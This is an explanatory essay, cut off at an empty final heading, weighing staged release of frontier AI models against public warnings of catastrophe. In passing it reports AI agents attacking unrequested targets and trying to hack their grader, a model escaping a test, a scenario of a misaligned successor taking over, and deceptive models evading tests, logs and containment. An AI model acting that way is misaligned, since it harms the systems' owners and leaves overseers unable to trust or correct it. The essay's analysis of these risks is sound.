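# Gradual AI model release and public warnings of catastrophic risk

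## What staged release and public warnings are

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can respond publicly to the dangers they see by releasing the models in steps and learning from what users do with them, or by warning the public that the technology may cause a catastrophe. In November 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a New York conference that contact with the real world is the only known way to make AI safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the New York Times. Two months earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down because a swarm of AI agents could soon do catastrophic damage.

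### Staged release

Staged release means making a model available in planned steps, with time between them to study its effects. OpenAI used the phrase in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The phrase then had a fairly exact meaning, which was to release the weights of a weaker version, watch what happened, and then release those of the full one. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. Stein-Perlman explains in *Staged release* that the phrase has since become vaguer because discussion has moved to models that users reach only through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model on the company's own servers. He writes that it can now mean releasing a weaker version before the full model, giving the full model to a small number of users first, or releasing it with some features switched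 off, such as plugins and fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data).

Government pressure can prompt a developer to release a model in stages. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to select partners after the Trump administration pressed for a staggered release, then opened it to the public in July 2026 after weeks of talks with officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

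Staged release benefits a developer mainly by letting it withdraw the model, which nobody can do once the weights are public. While a small group uses a model on the company's servers, the company can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption, and any flaw harms fewer people, as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*.

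Stein-Perlman is lukewarm about staged release. He argues that new models rarely go far beyond what is already public, so there is little need to release them in stages. A lab that tested its models well, left a safety margin and watched for misuse would gain little from staging. But he did not think any lab was doing all of that very well, and he expected staging to become more important once a fairly small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. That may now be the case for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in *Path to Astra*, meaning that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Stein-Perlman's tentative advice for such a model would be to withhold fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and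 work through long tasks) at first, or to grant them only to users the lab trusts or can watch closely. He adds that he had just made this up and that a better request probably exists.

### Where it sits between closed and open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options on a scale of six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022:

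1. Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen started here.
2. Gradual or staged, as with GPT-2.
3. Hosted. Outsiders type into a website or app and get an answer, as with ChatGPT or Midjourney.
4. Cloud or API access. Outsiders can build on the model and study it more closely, and the developer can still track and limit what they do. GPT-3 came out this way.
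5. Downloadable. Outsiders get the weights, but the developer keeps back something else, such as the training data.
6. Fully open. Everything is public, as with the BLOOM model, which a research community of more than a thousand people built.

More open release makes outside audits and research easier and leaves less power with the few organisations that can afford to build such systems, but it also makes misuse harder to control. In Solaiman's data, the more powerful language models, especially those from large companies, tended to be more closed.

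Staged release describes a movement between levels of access, while the other five levels on this scale describe how much access outsiders have at a given moment. Stability AI, for example, opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman thinks serious research on social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years, so researchers would have learned little from a stage that short even if it had gone to plan.

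A developer also has to decide whether to gate access, that is, limit it to people it chooses. It can gate hosted, API or downloadable access, but gating works poorly for downloads because people share the files.

### Three neighbouring terms

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing a series of increasingly capable models and using lessons from each to make the next one safer. Staged release, by contrast, applies to a single model. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a single jump, according to a company statement reproduced in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. It now treats the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The strategy depends heavily on this continuity, because the lessons may not carry over to a future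 model that differs from its predecessors in a way that matters for safety.

Another reason, which Altman (2026) gives in *Our principles*, is that society needs time to understand and absorb each level of capability. He also wrote there that OpenAI does not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy. His November remark about the only known way sounds stronger, but one line from a conference stage is weak evidence of a change in policy.

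Restricted release means giving a model only to selected users, such as security teams. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, under a programme called Project Glasswing. To outsiders, a restricted release can look the same as the first step of a staged one. They may not learn whether the developer has planned a next step until it happens. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* recommends turning the arrangement into a regular release process, which would more or less merge the two.

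Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without any public release. Stein-Perlman uses "deployment" to include use that never leaves the lab, and "release" only when a model has outside users. A company that announces it is holding a model back may therefore still be using it internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that some unreleased models were too unsafe to release, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

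*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's public release looks bad on most people's values, unless one cares narrowly about human misuse over the following weeks or months. One reason is that delay may add to an extreme concentration of power.

### What the warnings are about

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of essential systems. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. Both involve more severe harm than European law requires for "systemic risk". Gipiškis and colleagues define systemic risk as risk that threatens things like public health, security or fundamental rights, with harms that can spread quickly through the chain of firms that build on a model. A wave of automated fraud, for example, might count as systemic but be far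 less severe than a catastrophe.

People who warn about AI are not always warning of the same harm. In September 2026, Amodei described a swarm of agents taking over the internet and possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. In the same month, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic warned of existential risk, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

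Harm on either scale could come from misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, or from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Staged release does much more to prevent misuse, and Stein-Perlman discusses only misuse by people outside the lab. A misaligned model can do damage before anyone outside has access to it. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026 were attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and they also tried to hack the system that was grading them.

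### Three kinds of public warning

A public warning is a statement in which a developer, its leaders or its staff tell a general audience that AI may cause a catastrophe. These warnings contain rather different claims.

Some warnings are about one model. OpenAI rated Astra as having a specific capability, and an outside tester with access can check whether it does. Warnings about the technology in general are forecasts, which are much harder to check. No test of a present model could show whether the departing researcher was right about AI killing everyone, although tests could make the claim more or less plausible.

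Calls to slow or stop go further than warnings, because they recommend that other people act. A listener can fully accept the forecast and still reject the recommendation, for instance because they expect a rival country to carry on. Amodei's September essay contains both a general warning and a call to slow, and it helps to judge them separately.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Altman describes pacing in much the same way, writing in a post that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, asks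 for an actual pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

### Two separate choices

Whether to release a model and whether to warn the public are separate decisions, and developers have made them in all four combinations.

| | Warn | Stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Release | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" and prepares to release it with stronger safeguards (2026) | Meta offers models to the public, and its chief executive rejects a coordinated slowdown (2026) |
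| Withhold | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos to selected users and warns of what it can do (2026) | DeepMind announces Gopher and keeps it closed, without warning of a catastrophe (2021) |

The examples of staying quiet fit less neatly than the others. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does talk about safety. According to Huamani, he holds that every lab has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safe training requires. He is "quiet" only in that he does not join the others in issuing warnings. Gopher is in the table because DeepMind disclosed it publicly. Solaiman points out that only a small group inside the company knows that the most closed systems exist, so that box of the table probably holds cases that no outsider could list.

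One company can also fall into several categories at once. Four weeks after the Astra rating, OpenAI halted the rollout of a more advanced model over safety concerns, and the next day Altman presented a new always-on agent, as AsiaOne reported in *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Why they still pull apart

A company can release its models gradually and also warn the public that AI may cause a catastrophe, but each makes the other harder to explain. People who hear the warnings will wonder whether selling the technology is reckless, while those who see it sold to everyone will tend to conclude that the danger is manageable or that the company never believed in it. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes executives who acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic and race to make it more powerful anyway.

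One of the executives' answers is that the releases and the warnings concern different models. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI described a school of thought that regards AI as "normal technology", which spreads as the printing press did and gives society a chance to adapt. OpenAI put the AI of that time roughly in this category and concluded that it should spread everywhere. That was before OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical. The answer gets weaker as the models on sale become more like the ones in the warnings.

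Altman also told Politico that he would accept some hacks, scams and misuse in exchange for wide access, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. This position holds up if the tolerable harms come first and developers learn from them how to prevent the intolerable ones, but it fails if a model can go from causing minor harm to causing major harm without much in between.

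In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so a careful company can warn of great danger and still reduce it by taking part. Lifland disagrees about the numbers more than the logic. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without an international deal.

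Observers who cannot settle such questions often look for a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would not accept the loss it involves. Withholding a finished model that customers would pay for is an obvious candidate, but a speech is easy to give insincerely.

### The main parties

OpenAI wants AI in as many hands as possible and now supports pacing too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company wants to avoid both "blind optimism" and "doomerism" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He calls it unacceptable for one lab to hold the technology and share out the gains. Asked in November about Anthropic's safety practices, he said that he did not know whether they were safe and that more caution was needed now (Katz, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, 2026).

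Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and issues the most detailed warnings of any large developer. It relies on what Amodei calls a race to the top, the idea that a successful, careful developer pushes its rivals to adopt safer practices. He considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

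Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are among those who want development stopped. They would use a pause to seek an agreement with China. They would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible.

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is among those who think the warnings are misplaced. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that he calls the worries "made up". Huang says market forces already make companies careful and that no new laws are needed. Other critics suspect the motives behind the warnings. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to serve themselves.

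## The case for releasing models gradually

Most of the public case for gradual release comes from OpenAI, which has restated it several times since 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", where AGI meant systems generally smarter than humans. It wanted to deploy weaker versions first to have fewer "one shot to get it right" situations. It added that planning without practical experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. The argument did not depend on believing the danger was small, since OpenAI also said it would operate as if the risks were existential.

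However, OpenAI wrote in the same document that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, for instance if deployment empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". It did not explain how anyone would know when the balance had shifted.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives more of the reasoning behind the company's shift from expecting a single jump to expecting a series of systems. With a single jump, developers would learn little from earlier systems about the one that matters, and could only practice for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it held back GPT-2 for this reason. On the continuous path it now expects, OpenAI writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It adds that some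 people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety and others as a chance to learn, depending on which path they expected.

### What users find that testers miss

Laboratory tests check for faults that someone thought of in advance. OpenAI's staff often start from a threat model, which describes how a particular harm could happen, and then test for the abilities that would make it possible. Once the model is public, people use it in ways the staff never imagined, and some try hard to break it. The company monitors this use, turns new problems into new tests, changes the training or the filters, and applies these improvements to the next model. OpenAI says that real-world use "guides the research for the next generation of safety measures".

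Wide use also reveals rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a trial of ten thousand conversations has about a one per cent chance of showing it, while a public service that handles a hundred million will show it about a hundred times. But each of those hundred cases may also hurt someone. The method therefore suits faults that do little harm, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice, and is no use for a fault so harmful that society could not tolerate it even once.

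Developers can learn some of this without releasing a model to the public. When OpenAI found new kinds of failure in its model for long tasks in 2026, its own staff were the ones using it. That case supports the claim that use reveals problems that tests miss, but it is weaker support for public release.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, which a writer at the AI Futures Project published when Anthropic had been withholding Claude Mythos from the public for four months, gives a decent reply to this. Companies use their newest models internally for AI research, including work on the next models, so a misaligned model could shape its successors. The writer grants that internal use may help a company judge whether a model is aligned, but would prefer to try the model first in settings where less is at stake. Ordinary public use is mostly such a setting, at least for a model that cannot help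 anyone commit mass murder.

In its statements, OpenAI says that public use exposes important faults but does not say how many, so the evidence has to come from the record of the releases.

### Small steps and time to adapt

If capabilities grow in small steps, each surprise should be small too. OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradual change gives policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It said gradual change also lets people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

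*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Much of the work on risks from advanced AI concentrates on the start of the chain, by changing what developers build or who can get it. Adaptation takes those things as given and tries to reduce the damage at later steps.

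Bernardi and colleagues' running example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its systems. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff names and contact details private, which they call avoidance. It can train staff to spot the emails and restrict who may open sensitive files, which they call defence. If the criminal still gets in, what they call remedy could include false documents planted among the real ones, which make the stolen files less useful to a foreign state that buys them.

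Bernardi and colleagues think society will need such measures because limits on developers become harder to enforce as costs fall. The computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If one careful company withholds a capability, others will probably offer it before long, so the value of withholding it depends on whether anybody uses the delay to prepare.

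Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier AI systems gradually because it gives society more time to adapt and lets companies monitor how people use a model while few have access to it. Society can use that time to go through a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and measuring whether they worked.

But the cycle can be very slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. AI often causes harm less directly than cigarettes do, and it changes much faster. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage may be permanent. Mass unemployment, for example, could destabilise a society in ways that are harder to repair than the first stages of automation.

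The case for gradual release tends to confuse smaller steps with slower progress. If a company divides a year's progress into twelve releases instead of two, each release is less surprising, but a parliament still has only a year to deal with all of it. Institutions would have more time only if development slowed or if they learned about a capability well before it spread. As an example of early notice, Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work to protect infrastructure from cyberattack in anticipation of AI tools that find security flaws. The agencies acted on a forecast, which suggests that adaptation can begin with a warning as well as with a release.

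OpenAI conceded much of this in 2023. It thought that slower progress in the final stages before very powerful AI would be easier to make safe, and that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments to give society time to adapt, even if they had solved the technical problems.

### Judging AI by using it

Another argument is that people judge AI better after using it than after reading about it. OpenAI wanted people to "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of its systems. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman wrote that releasing early versions lets people "form intuitions". He called the strategy one of the company's best decisions.

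The idea is plausible enough. Someone who asks a model for a program and gets one that half works learns about both its ability and its limits, without having to decide whether to trust the company, as they would if they had only read that the model can write software. This matters for policy too, since Bernardi and colleagues count shared understanding among the things a society needs before it can put any adaptation into practice.

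The AI Futures writer's version of the argument is more pointedly political. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published, AI begins to improve itself explosively inside one company while the public uses models that are months behind. Only the company and a few senior officials can see what is happening, which contributes to a failure to act in time. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, the writer guesses that showing a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, misses most of the benefit. The scenario illustrates how secrecy could delay action but isn't evidence that it would, and neither the writer nor Altman compares people who have used AI with people who have only read about it.

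Experience with current models may also mislead people about later ones. A person who has relied on a helpful assistant for three years has good evidence about that assistant, and may be slower to believe that a later one is dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI is improving exponentially, and that people who respond only to the effects they can already observe will respond too late. Using present models is probably a good way to correct mistaken ideas about them, but it is much less clear that it prepares anyone for the next one.

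### Defenders, power and the price of wide access

Altman adds in his April 2026 statement of principles that no company can protect the world alone. He writes that a future model may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and that the defence would have to include countermeasures that work against any pathogen, which would take far more than one lab. As models get better at hacking, defenders need to use the same models quickly to secure critical infrastructure and the open-source software that much of the internet runs on.

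*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a lecture given at Harvard, describes how frontier AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. The flaws were disclosed as part of an urgent effort to repair software worldwide, and some people called the disclosures "Black October". Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, expects other abilities that are useful for both attack and defence to follow, each setting off a rush to use it for defence first.

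All this shows that defenders need strong models, but not that everyone should get them at the same time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that widely available systems may lag behind the frontier, and that defenders could use this lag to find and fix flaws with frontier models before attackers find them with ordinary ones. This supports giving defenders a head start through restricted release. General release has the advantage of reaching defenders whom no company would have thought to invite, such as volunteers who maintain obscure software, but it also gives attackers access on the same day.

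Another argument for gradual release, separate from the one about defence, is that it spreads power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) states that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". If only one company can use the best models, it gains an advantage over rivals, customers and eventually governments, and nobody outside can check how it uses that advantage. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Altman said in August 2026 that some people are so nervous about AI escaping human control that they would trade a lot of liberty for safety. He worried that this fear could leave AI in the hands of a few. On this view, even sincere warnings of catastrophe can do harm.

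The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* makes the good point that Altman contrasts a few companies controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with the public having access to it, and leaves out the possibility of many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain a central supplier while describing itself as a force for decentralisation. This objection is strongest for models that people can reach only through a company's servers. A billion users may each gain a great deal from such a model, but the company still sets the terms and can cut any of them off. Releasing the weights would spread power much further, but the company could no longer withdraw the model.

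In his October 2026 interview with Politico, Stanciuc reported, Altman said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" with wide access to AI, for the sake of the technology's benefits and of "people having the agency". He accepted some misuse but not a serious loss of control, and he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He said he understood why some would entrust such a dangerous technology to a single lab, but called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules Anthropic had proposed would apply only to frontier models.

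Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, interprets Altman's remarks as a request to excuse the industry while its models break into other people's systems. He adds that OpenAI had announced a pause in its frontier development only a week before, after its next model showed too many signs of dangerous behaviour. That pause could equally be an example of the line Altman was drawing between small harms and the catastrophic one he rules out. The interview does leave open who would bear the small harms. Most technologies, such as cars, harm some people who did not choose them, and societies accept this when the benefits are large and the harms are limited. Altman's estimate that the good will be "orders of magnitude" greater is a guess about the benefits. Limiting the harms is harder, and he did not explain how OpenAI would know that a model causing many small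 harms could not also cause a catastrophic one.

### The argument against holding models back

The AI Futures paper *Beware delaying public deployment* reaches a similar conclusion about release, though its view of AI is much darker. It explains why the natural safety plan of withholding a model from the public until it passes testing may protect against the wrong danger.

Suppose a company uses a model internally to automate its AI research. That model builds a more capable one, which takes over after the company eventually releases it. The disaster happens after the public release, but its cause is the aims of the internal model, which might be its own or those of a few people who control it. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5, and by December 2027 the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. The killing starts only in 2030, more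 than two years after it became too late to stop the takeover.

The writer doubts that the company could withhold a dangerous model indefinitely. A model capable of taking over could pretend to be safe during tests or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competitors and governments would press for the use of such a valuable model. It might also escape, or somebody might steal it.

Delaying public release would widen the gap between the models a company has and those available to everyone else. The public would understand less about frontier AI, outside safety researchers would have worse models to study and work with, and power would concentrate inside the company. The writer tentatively advises companies not to delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The writer worries that several laws delay public release while internal use continues. California's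 SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model.

The writer concedes that delaying the first models that carry a non-negligible risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. The effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, because public use helps people understand the threat and lets more defenders prepare, while a long delay followed by a sudden release could leave society unprepared. Biology and hacking may also call for different policies. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology.

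The writer allows that, if misuse were the only concern, the best strategy might be to keep public models well behind the frontier, giving defenders as large a lead as possible. That would take discipline and a great deal of money. Prompt release has another drawback, which the writer thinks may be the largest: rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or train on its outputs. The writer still guesses that the benefits of prompt release outweigh this, but is "far from confident" that laws which delay release do more harm than good.

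This argument is stronger than OpenAI's on one point, since it explains why a company that builds a dangerous model does not make anyone safe by withholding it from the public. It is also less convenient for OpenAI, because the writer would rather slow development and considers public release better only if development continues anyway.

### Continuous progress can still be too fast

OpenAI's version of the case assumes that AI develops along a continuous path. The main criticism of that premise is *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The paper gives its author's views, not those of the whole institute.

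Forecasters normally call progress "continuous" when it stays on the trend one would have drawn from past data, and that trend can be very steep. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI predicted that AGI will begin to transform the world within a few years, and that the world afterwards will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. If five centuries of change took ten years, about a century's worth would happen in the two years a government might take to write a law. The ten years is only illustrative, since OpenAI gave no end date, but the example shows that continuous progress does not guarantee time to learn. The author suspects that OpenAI wants the transition to sound both manageable and revolutionary.

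The second objection is that safety methods that work on one model may not work on later, more capable ones. Developers currently align models largely by having people judge their behaviour. OpenAI wrote in 2023, in a passage that MIRI's author quotes, that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are, and so "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". OpenAI's 2025 statement recommends remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes, but the author replies that a capable enough superintelligence could probably get round nearly any of them. Altman expressed a similar doubt on his blog in 2015, writing that he was not very optimistic that measures such as keeping AI on computers with no outside connection would stop anything except accidents.

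Learning from use stops working once a model can deceive its overseers. A weak model that misbehaves usually gets caught, so its failures appear in the logs and engineers can work on them. A model capable of such deception leaves clean logs, as does a safe one, so a long run of successful releases fits either explanation just when developers most need to tell the two apart. The earlier fixes may even have taught engineers to trust clean logs that are no longer evidence of safety.

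OpenAI's partial answer is that more capable AI may help align its successors, though it admits this is "not yet proven". MIRI's author thinks the plan is dangerous because nobody knows whether AI would be able to solve alignment before it could cause a catastrophe. If the two abilities arrive together, developers could learn what they need only from a model capable of causing a catastrophe, which they should not have built.

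The reply is partly unfair. The author reads OpenAI's preference for learning from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles" as a claim that companies can get meaningful evidence only by building more frontier models. But "just" implies that theory also has a role, and the 2025 statement also says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The author is still right on the larger point that researchers have no scientific duty to run an experiment they think may kill everyone, and that uncertainty about the result is a reason to wait.

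Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* takes a position between the two, supporting iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. But he thinks AI has already made several jumps in capability, possibly including GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. He expects that the greater capability from a future jump could both make safeguards fail and make that failure more dangerous. He writes that the strategy can work only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

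### What would have to be true

Gradual release can keep people safe only if dangerous faults appear in milder forms first. Misuse often follows this pattern. Petty fraud usually comes before very ambitious fraud, and unskilled criminal hackers give defenders some practice. Misalignment may follow it too while models are clumsy, but the argument about clean logs gives a reason to expect this pattern to end.

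Developers and institutions must also be able to fix the problems they find before the next large step. A company can change a filter in an afternoon, but retraining staff across an economy takes years. The fixes have to work on the next model, which is more likely if it resembles the last one than if developers have changed how they train it. Gradual release also helps only if the danger comes from public use. The AI Futures writer argues that careful release comes too late if a model can cause the worst harm inside the company.

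Finally, somebody has to be willing to stop. In its 2023 clause, OpenAI promised to change course if the balance shifted, and the first possible cause it listed was the empowerment of malicious actors. In September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra its first model with Critical hacking ability, and responded with stronger safeguards for the release. That may well have been sensible, but because the clause named no threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI decided that the balance had not shifted or simply kept going.

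Defenders of gradual release can grant that lessons from one model may not carry over to the next. Their best reply is that withholding a model achieves little if the company keeps building its successor. The developer would face the same unknown next model with less experience, and everyone else would face it with none. Withholding may also lead to a larger jump when a rival releases something similar. MIRI would answer that companies should stop building too. But one company cannot make the whole industry stop, so gradual release may be the best of a poor set of choices for a company that expects the others to continue.

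Defenders can also point out, as Altman did in April, that they never meant gradual release to work alone. The 2025 statement foresees models whose risks are unacceptable even given the benefits, and says OpenAI might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed without releasing the AI itself.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in November 2026, goes further by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Here they concede a good part of MIRI's case. They write that they would rather never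 build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold of capability, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But a threshold that a company cannot pass without evidence is a limit for as long as the evidence is missing. It is harder to see where the confidence will come from. If it comes mainly from years of watching weaker models behave well, the proposal relies on lessons that may not carry over to stronger ones. At least some of the confidence would have to come from tests that a deceptive model could not pass, and nobody yet knows how to build those for a model much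 smarter than its testers.

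## The case for warning the public

An AI company can warn the public about the risks it fears even if it cannot yet trust its own tests. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, also signed it. The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

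The sentence gave no mechanism, date or remedy, which probably made it easier to sign. It also gave no reason why the public, rather than governments or other engineers, needed to hear this. People who favour warnings have since offered several, some better than others.

### A right to know

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction and planned to show its film in cinemas. *rcc's Shortform*, by the forum user rcc (2026), quotes MIRI's chief executive objecting that companies are pursuing superintelligence although "the public never agreed to the risks".

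One argument for warning the public is that people have a right to know about serious risks they did not choose, and an AI catastrophe would harm even those who have never used a chatbot. Doctors accept a similar duty to tell patients what could go wrong in an operation, even when the news is upsetting. On this argument, the public should be warned even if the warning does no good. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can refuse the operation, while the public can refuse the risk from AI only through politics. The right to know is worth much less if people have no way to act on what they learn.

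In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that this right is largely unmet. Alfour, who devised a campaign for ControlAI, a group that lobbies against superintelligence, thinks most ordinary people and policymakers have not heard of extinction risk or of what preventing it would take. He complains that most AI policy organisations act as if their problem were persuading people, and so worry too much about looking respectable. If he is right, stating the risk plainly matters more than finding a clever way to present it.

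But a plain warning can still be uninformative. rcc likes the idea of MIRI's campaign but criticises the film for never defining superintelligence or explaining why it would threaten anyone. Viewers hear that human extinction would be bad, which they already knew. To respect a right to know, speakers have to say at least what might happen, how likely they think it is and what they are unsure about.

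### What developers see first

Developers also know things that nobody else does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that people in his position "could see clearly where the exponential was going", while anyone who judged AI by what it could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. The exponential is the steady growth in AI's abilities as companies train it with more computing power. Amodei considers it his duty as an AI leader to be open about the risks.

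Anthropic's staff also saw AI writing much of the company's code and speeding up work on its next models, as he had described in January. Customers using the public version could not see this.

This gives developers much more authority on some questions than on others. Outsiders should take it seriously when a developer reports that a model broke out of a test. But whether a later model will cause millions of deaths also depends on criminals, hospitals, armies and governments, about which AI engineers have no special knowledge. Amodei concedes that, in the years when the danger was hard to convey, nobody knew exactly what AI's effects would be.

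People who follow AI closely can also disagree sharply about the forecast. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, though he considers the present the most important of all times. (A company called Mechanize sponsored the post, and Decker promises that his views are independent of it.)

### Why rules, and why the public

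A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence while its rivals carry on. Slowing them all down requires a rule that binds every company. The companies can't easily write one themselves, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, as Amodei noted in September. But governments rarely restrict a lucrative industry unless voters want them to.

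The most practical reason for addressing the public is that public concern can move policymakers to act. Amodei thought the backlash against unregulated AI had made them unusually open to doing so. He calls public concern in response to honest disclosure "democratic accountability working as it should", and rejects the view of some people in the industry that fear of AI is a public-relations problem that better marketing would fix.

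However, public concern may produce the wrong rules. In January, Amodei complained that much of the backlash was aimed at problems he considers insignificant, such as data centres' water use. A legislator who responds to concerns about water may do nothing about catastrophic risk.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is less worried about clumsy regulation. She thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little, and that bad rules will very often just slow AI down by accident. She compares worrying about overregulation to a person on fire who won't let anyone put it out for fear of never getting warm again. Her reasoning works if the chance of extinction is substantial. Someone who shares Decker's view of the next three years will give more weight to the harm from delay, as does Amodei, whose father died of a disease that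 became curable a few years later.

### Waiting for the first catastrophe

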